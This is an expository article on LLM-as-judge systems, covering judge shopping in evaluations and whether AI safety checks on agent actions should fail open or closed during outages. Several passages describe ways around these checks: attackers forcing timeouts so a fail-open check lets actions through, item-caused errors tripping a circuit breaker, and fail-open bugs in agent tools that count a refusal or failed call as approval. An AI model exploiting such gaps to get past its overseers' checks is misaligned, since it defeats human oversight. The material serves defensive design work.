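Even when a published evaluation gives only one verdict per item, the researcher may have shopped for a judge by running several on the whole set and reporting the one that gave the best result. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges pick the better chatbot response in 4,000 cases that a person had also judged. They then ranked nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts. The correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its low figure.

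Human votes placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine, but two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, placed it fourth. Anthropic could have gained three places by using either of them as the judge. Someone shopping for a favorable judge would have to test the judges first, though, because knowing who made a judge doesn't reliably show which chatbots it will favor. Haiku, also from Anthropic, rated Anthropic's chatbots lower than people did, and Luna, from OpenAI, rated them much higher.

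Ayyagari also found that results depended on the judge. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, such as a newer model beating an older one, 12 held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only 8 held in every run with every judge. Only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above a large Qwen model on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Favoritism may explain this, but an output limit had also cut off some answers, and the judges may have penalized the truncation differently.

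Rerunning one judge can change a ranking. Yorke made three identical runs and compared GPT-4.1 mini's scores with published results for 27 other models. The model placed 11th, 7th and 11th, so a developer who reported only the second run could claim a rank four places higher.

The problem is worse when a researcher needs only one statistically significant result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. By choosing a model and prompt after seeing the results, a researcher could have found an effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed. Where an effect was real, the researcher could have hidden it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. Even for researchers who don't choose this way, the best models led to wrong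 conclusions on about 31% of hypotheses. These models labelled texts instead of grading answers, but a researcher has the same freedom to choose a judge's model and prompt.

Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register the model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a study for a model that does not exist yet, so nobody can try the model first. Yorke recommends choosing a few reasonable alternative setups in advance and reporting the results of all of them, including an unchanged repeat of each.

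Registration makes later changes visible, though it does not prevent all of them. Han and Kim registered six judges but dropped one because they had not opened the hosting account it needed. They had already seen the results of the three Anthropic judges when they dropped it. They disclosed the change, so readers can check whether it mattered. Their first hypothesis required a median correlation with the human ranking above 0.8, and the five remaining judges had a median of 0.667. Even if the sixth judge had matched the human ranking perfectly, the median would have been 0.778, and the hypothesis would still have failed.

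### Courts and credit ratings

US federal courts try to prevent people from choosing their judge. According to the U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), most district courts assign cases at random, but some assign them to a judge in the division where the plaintiff files. If that division has only one judge, the plaintiff can choose the judge by choosing where to file. In 2024, the courts' policy-making body called for judges to be selected at random from the whole district in civil cases that seek to block or compel government action. Each court still controls its own assignments, and the ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reports that the policy is nonbinding guidance.

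A chain of AI judges can use a random draw instead of a fixed order, since either method keeps interested parties from choosing their judge. But a random draw offers little protection if a submitter can withdraw an item and resubmit it until it goes to a favorable judge.

Credit ratings show that shopping can cause bias even when every judge is unbiased. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models sellers of financial assets who can obtain several ratings and disclose only the best. If three agencies are right on average but make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one grade, the highest of their ratings is on average 0.85 grades too high. In the model, sellers gain little by shopping for ratings of simple assets, on which agencies agree, and more for complex ones, on which they differ. Competition between agencies worsens the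 bias by giving sellers more ratings to choose from. Shopping among AI judges likewise has the most effect on close calls, where their verdicts vary most.

### When a second opinion is legitimate

Second opinions are still worth allowing, because a ban would leave a wrong rejection in place even if a better judge could easily correct it, and would make every abstention final. A second opinion is legitimate when the rule for seeking it does not depend on whether the answer was "approve" or "reject". A developer can test this by swapping the two words everywhere in the log and checking whether the program would have made the same calls in the same order.

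Escalation after a stated abstention passes this test, and so does escalation below a confidence threshold if the threshold is the same for both verdicts. If the program accepts an approval at a confidence of 0.6 but requires 0.9 for a rejection, it will send more rejections than approvals to another judge. Unequal thresholds can be reasonable when one error is much worse than the other. For example, a developer may want more confidence before approving a dangerous command. But the developer should then set the thresholds in advance and report how often each kind of error occurs.

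A blind rule can also overturn confident verdicts. For example, the program can send a random 5% of all verdicts to a second judge and let a third settle any disagreement. Appeals are harder to make neutral because people mostly appeal the verdicts they dislike. A developer can limit this bias by requiring new evidence, such as a source that the first judge did not have, and by reviewing a similar share of approvals.

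Another safeguard is to accept a conclusion only if two judges reach it independently. The second judge can then remove a conclusion but cannot supply a missing one. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of chatbots where human votes showed a clear winner. Individually, three low-cost judges reached conclusions that matched the human winner 80% of the time on average. Conclusions shared by two judges from different providers matched it 90% of the time. The whole gain came from filtering out mistakes by GPT-6 Luna. Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of the 23 pairs and shared their one mistake, so requiring them to agree made no difference. Pairing either judge with Luna left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion.

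## Timeouts and outages: letting through or blocking

When a call to a judge fails, there is no verdict, but an agent's command may still be waiting. The program has to decide how long to wait for the judge, how often to retry, which other judge to call and, if none answers, whether to run the command.

### From the time limit to the default

The time limit comes first. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that checks prompts to coding agents for confidential data, waits 10 seconds by default. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*, documentation for a checker that plugs into the model gateway LiteLLM, gives a default of 30. A short limit turns slow judgments into failures, especially on long items. A long limit makes everyone wait, and retries multiply the wait. According to LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API*, which explains how to connect other checkers to the gateway, the longest possible wait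 is

time limit × (retries + 1).

With a 5-second limit per attempt and the permitted maximum of five retries, one check can take 30 seconds, and a chain of three such judges can take 90. Developers can cap the total delay by setting one deadline for the whole chain.

A retry helps if the fault is brief, such as a dropped connection. If each attempt failed independently 2% of the time, three attempts in a row would all fail only 8 times in a million. During an outage, the attempts all fail for the same reason, so the program needs a limit on retries.

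Other errors never clear up by themselves. If a provider has retired a model, every request that names it returns "not found", and every request with a wrong access key fails too. Retrying only delays the next step and hides a mistake that a developer needs to fix. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for a content moderation check, therefore stops at once on permanent errors, but makes up to three attempts when the provider reports a rate limit or a server error. If judge 1 fails because its model was retired, the chain can continue with another judge, but a malformed request will probably fail with that judge too.

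Retries can also make a brief fault worse. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes an evaluation with 100 agents running in parallel when the provider briefly returned an error. All 100 waited the same fixed time and retried together, exceeding the provider's rate limit each time, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Adding a random delay to each retry spreads the requests out.

If the retries fail, the program can switch to an equivalent judge, ideally a copy of the same model on another provider's servers. Some products rule this out. According to LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the gateway turns off retries and standard fallbacks for its built-in judge so that the chosen judge "stays authoritative". This prevents an unplanned change of judge, but it also means that a single dropped connection triggers the default action.

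A *circuit breaker* is a switch that stops calls to a failing service. *Fail-Open LLM Architecture*, a company blog post by A3E Ecosystem, describes its three states. While the breaker is closed, calls go through. After a set number of failures (five in the post's example), it opens and the program skips the judge. After 60 seconds it becomes half-open and allows one test call. The breaker closes if that call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

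Suppose a judge with a 30-second time limit receives one request per second and goes down for four hours. Without a circuit breaker, the program makes 14,400 calls and waits 30 seconds for each. With a breaker, it makes about 35 calls before the fifth call times out, then one test call every 90 seconds, for a total of roughly 200 calls.

The breaker should count only failures that point to a fault in the service. If it counted rejections or abstentions, a run of bad or difficult items would switch off a working judge. Errors caused by the item being judged shouldn't count either. Otherwise, where the default is to let items through, anyone able to cause five such errors could switch off the check for every user for a minute.

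Retries and circuit breakers don't help when a failure is reported as a success. Pandey and Singh also found a bug in which two processes updated the same conversation and one erased the other's message, even though every request returned a success code. A judge given such a conversation would return a normal verdict on an incomplete text.

### How often every judge is down

Suppose a command needs approval from three judges, each checking something different, and each is available 99.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, all three are available

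0.995³ = 0.985,

or 98.5% of the time. One judge is down for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, while at least one of the three is down for 10.7 hours. If any one of the three judges would do, the chain would be stuck only when all three were down, which would happen for about a third of a second per month.

The 99.5% is slightly pessimistic compared with the past record of OpenAI's API. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri et al., 2025) reports 7,891 minutes of outages between February 2021 and August 2024, or 0.42% of the time. OpenAI counts a partial outage as 30% of a full one, which reduces the share of downtime to 0.18%.

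The assumption of independence is more doubtful. A backup at the same provider may share judge 1's login system, network and account limits. If 80% of judge 1's downtime also takes down the backup, both are down for at least 2.9 hours a month, only slightly less than judge 1's own 3.6 hours. If their outages were independent, both would be down for about a minute a month.

How much downtime two models share depends on the provider. Chu and colleagues found that failures spread less between OpenAI's services than between Anthropic's. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 severe incidents in Microsoft's model-serving system over three months. About 96% affected a single endpoint, the address through which programs reach a model, so a backup on another endpoint would usually have kept working. This is a share of incidents rather than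 hours, though, and one provider-wide outage can outlast many small ones. A backup at the same provider therefore helps when one model fails, but not when the systems that the models share fail.

Different providers can also fail at the same time. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages that overlapped for more than an hour, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) lists three explanations: an infrastructure issue at Anthropic, a routing error at OpenAI, and an outage at the Memphis compute center of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. SpaceXAI apologized to "impacted compute partners" without naming them. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffer overlapping service outages* notes that nobody has shown a common cause.

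If three services were each down 0.5% of the time independently, all three would be down at once for about one hour every 900 years. Outages can coincide more often than that, even without a common cause, because they cluster in time. Chu and colleagues found strong weekly patterns in failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A judge that runs on the developer's own hardware does not depend on any provider. Notebookcheck (2026) recommends local models for this reason, though it notes that they are not as good as the large cloud models.

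### Deriving the default from costs

When every judge is down, the program still has to let the item through or block it. Let q be the share of bad items, L the harm from letting one through and B the cost of blocking a good one. Letting an item through costs qL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q)B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

qL > (1 − q)B.

With q = 1%, L = 500 and B = 2, letting items through does 5 units of harm per item on average and blocking them does 1.98, so the program should block. With the same L and B, blocking does less harm whenever more than about 0.4% of items are bad. The developer doesn't need exact values for L and B, because only their ratio matters. At q = 1%, blocking is better if a missed bad item does more than 99 times as much harm as a blocked good one.

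*Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a practitioner's essay on tianpan.co, also suggests falling back to a cheaper check, such as a word filter or a small local classifier. The program can also ask a person. The table compares these options using the same q, L and B. Its other figures are invented, except for 13.6%, the share of planted commands that people caught in Anthropic's test of command approval.

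| Default during an outage | Bad items let through | Good items blocked | Cost of review | Average cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | 100% | 0% | 0 | 5.00 |
| Block everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1.98 |
| Use a small local classifier | 30% | 10% | 0 | 1.70 |
| Ask a person who catches 90% | 10% | 0% | 1 | 1.50 |
| Ask a person who catches 13.6% | 86.4% | 0% | 1 | 5.32 |

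A careful reviewer is the best choice here, but an inattentive one is worse than no check, because the review takes time and stops few bad items. The local classifier is better than blocking everything only if it catches at least 64% of bad items while blocking 10% of good ones.

### When failures cluster on bad items

The q in the rule is the share of bad items among those whose calls fail, which can differ from the share among all items. If calls fail at rate f₁ on bad items and f₂ on good ones, then

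q among failures = q f₁ / (q f₁ + (1 − q) f₂).

Suppose 0.1% of all items are bad. If 1% of calls fail regardless of the item, 0.1% of the failures are on bad items, and letting the affected items through has a lower expected loss than blocking them (0.50 against 2.00). If calls fail on 10% of bad items and 1% of good ones, about 1% of the failures are on bad items, and blocking has the lower expected loss.

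Failures might cluster this way because hard items take longer to judge, or because someone is causing them on purpose. Acteon's *LLM Guardrails*, documentation for a gateway that checks actions before they run, warns that an attacker who can force timeouts gets past a check that fails open. It recommends alerting on the error rate first, because the denial rate may stay flat during such an attack.

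A judge's call can also fail because of what the item contains. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that a prompt returns an error if it triggers the filter built into the Azure OpenAI service. If a judge on that service is checking whether a violent message breaks a forum's rules, the filter may stop the request before it reaches the judge. A program that treats this error as an outage and fails open would publish a message that the filter had flagged.

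When a provider goes down completely, calls fail on good and bad items alike, so q starts at its usual level. An isolated failure while other calls succeed is more suspicious. A program could therefore let items through during a general outage and block them after an isolated failure, though people who know this rule may save their bad requests for an outage.

### What products do by default

Defaults differ even within LiteLLM. Its interface for outside checkers has two settings for errors, and both block by default. One covers an unreachable checker, including network errors, timeouts and certain server errors, and the other covers errors of any kind. The checker's reply must block the request, pass it unchanged or pass it with modifications, so "cannot tell" would be an error. LiteLLM's built-in judge lets the item through if the call fails or the verdict is unreadable, and records that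 it failed to respond. It scores items from 0 to 100, with a default pass mark of 80. If the judge is unsure and gives a score of 50, the default settings block the item, but if it writes "cannot tell", the item goes through.

Cisco AI Defense's *Fail modes* describes DefenseClaw, which inspects the prompts and tool calls of coding agents. It has separate settings for transport failures, where its gateway is down or returns a server error, and response failures, such as malformed output or a missing decision. By default, DefenseClaw lets the action through in both cases. Cisco considers a short gap in inspection better than disabling a developer's tool whenever the gateway restarts. It treats a bad response as a likely configuration error and recommends blocking on it in strict production systems. It recommends blocking on both types of failure only for regulated services with many customers.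 Some older settings named "fail_mode" have no effect, so developers should disconnect the gateway and check what happens.

Acteon blocks the action by default after any error, whether a timeout, a rate limit or an unreadable reply, and counts errors separately from denials. Earlier versions let the action through. According to Mend's *Error handling*, Mend's software continues after a failed check but marks the check as failed, and a strict mode raises an error instead. If Azure OpenAI's content filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter results, which the developer's program has to look for.

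| Product | Default after a failure | Can the program tell an abstention from a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, outside checkers | Block | No, "cannot tell" is an invalid reply |
| LiteLLM, built-in judge | Let through and record the failure | No, "cannot tell" is an unreadable verdict |
| Cisco AI Defense's DefenseClaw | Let through with a warning | From an outage, but not from malformed output |
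| Acteon | Block and count the error | Only if the abstention appears as low confidence in a valid reply |
| Mend | Continue and mark the check as failed | No, it documents no separate result for an abstention |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI filter | Continue with an error message | The filter has no result for an abstention |

### Advisory checks and safety checks

A3E Ecosystem argues that a model reviewing another model's output should not be able to stop the pipeline, except when the pipeline moves money or produces regulated output such as medical advice. Suppose a company produces 100,000 product descriptions, 2% of them bad, and a reviewer normally catches 80% of the bad ones. If the reviewer is down 0.5% of the time, 500 descriptions go without review. Letting them through publishes 8 bad descriptions that the reviewer would have caught, while blocking them withholds 490 good ones. For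 a quality check like this, letting unreviewed output through is usually better, as long as someone counts the skipped reviews. A3E Ecosystem treats it as a warning sign if more than 5% of reviews are skipped.

Blocking is usually the better default for safety and access decisions. *PolicyGuard* blocks a prompt after any timeout or unreadable reply, because a leak of confidential data is irreversible while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. The same reasoning applies to a command that could delete a database.

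When a system fails closed, anyone who can make the judge fail can stop the whole service. Blocking an action can also be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for a gate that checks a robot's actions, rejects ordinary actions when it cannot verify them. But it allows advance approval for a few emergency actions, such as stopping motion, releasing a dangerous force or asking a person for help. A coding agent may similarly need advance permission to stop a runaway process while its judge is down.

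### Cloudflare's outage of December 2025

Software can also fail closed without anyone having chosen it. This happened on December 5, 2025, at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers were changing its web firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. This exposed an old bug in the code that processed the firewall's rules. The code looked for a result that didn't exist and crashed, and affected websites returned errors to almost every request.

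The outage lasted about 25 minutes and hit customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. A component meant to block malicious requests had blocked nearly all requests to those customers' sites. A judge can cause the same kind of outage if the program running it treats every unexpected error as a refusal.

Cloudflare said it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". After an error such as a corrupt configuration file, the software would return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Some services would let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. sysdesign-wiki's *Fail-open vs fail-closed* quotes a May 2026 follow-up in which Cloudflare first tries the last working configuration and chooses between failing open and failing closed only if none is available.

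Cloudflare's report describes the harm from unplanned blocking. If the firewall had failed open, websites would have stayed online but without its protection against the vulnerability that the engineers were trying to block. The report does not estimate how many attacks would have got through, so it does not establish whether failing open would have been better.

Rolling back to the last working version also helps a chain of judges if a new prompt or parser has broken it. It doesn't help when the provider is down, because a verdict on an earlier command doesn't apply to a different one.

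### A separate default for abstentions

An abstention may need a different default from an outage because the share of bad items can differ. Take L = 500 and B = 2 again, and suppose 0.1% of commands are bad. A random outage leaves that share unchanged, so letting commands through has the lower expected loss. But if the judge abstains on 40% of bad commands and 5% of good ones, about 0.8% of the commands it abstains on are bad. The expected loss per command is then about 4 for letting them through and about 2 for blocking them, so the program should block them.

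Waiting helps with outages but not with abstentions, because a provider usually recovers within hours, while a judge that lacks a document will still lack it the next day. Abstentions are easier to send to people because they arrive at a steadier rate. If a service handles 1,000 commands an hour and its judge abstains on 5%, reviewers receive about 50 an hour, whereas an outage would send them all 1,000.

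Some systems already have a separate outcome for doubt. *PolicyGuard* has a "review" decision alongside "allow" and "block", and Temporal suggests sending "review" verdicts to a person. An optional policy checker in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, can return "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". But Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, found that the checker's code turns an empty reply, an unreadable reply or a failed request into "allow". Two later safeguards would block the action if the checker raised an error, but they aren't triggered because the failure has already been turned into "allow".

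Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model, and found 146 cases of such fail-open handling in 30 of the systems. An attack was technically possible in 23 of these cases, but the missing check would have hindered it in only one. STORM, a research agent, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects it only if the reply begins with "No", so a refusal to answer counts as approval.

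### Pausing an evaluation

An evaluation run can often avoid choosing between letting answers through and blocking them, because nobody is waiting for each verdict. The program can save the answers, stop when the circuit breaker opens and resume with the same judge once the provider recovers. The only drawback is the delay, and the run needs no rule for scoring failed calls. Pausing would also have kept the 100 agents in Pandey and Singh's evaluation from retrying against the rate limit.

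Pausing a run is usually better than switching to a different judge halfway through. If judge 1 grades the first half of the systems and a more lenient judge grades the rest, the second half may look better only because the judge changed. If the developer can't wait, the replacement should grade every answer, including those judge 1 has already graded.

Live traffic can pause only for as long as the delay does little harm. A comment can wait an hour for moderation, but holding a customer's payment for an hour has much the same effect as blocking it. Some evaluations can't wait long either. In reinforcement learning, expensive hardware may sit idle until the judge returns its scores. A provider may also retire the judge during a long pause, and the developer would then have to regrade everything with another model.
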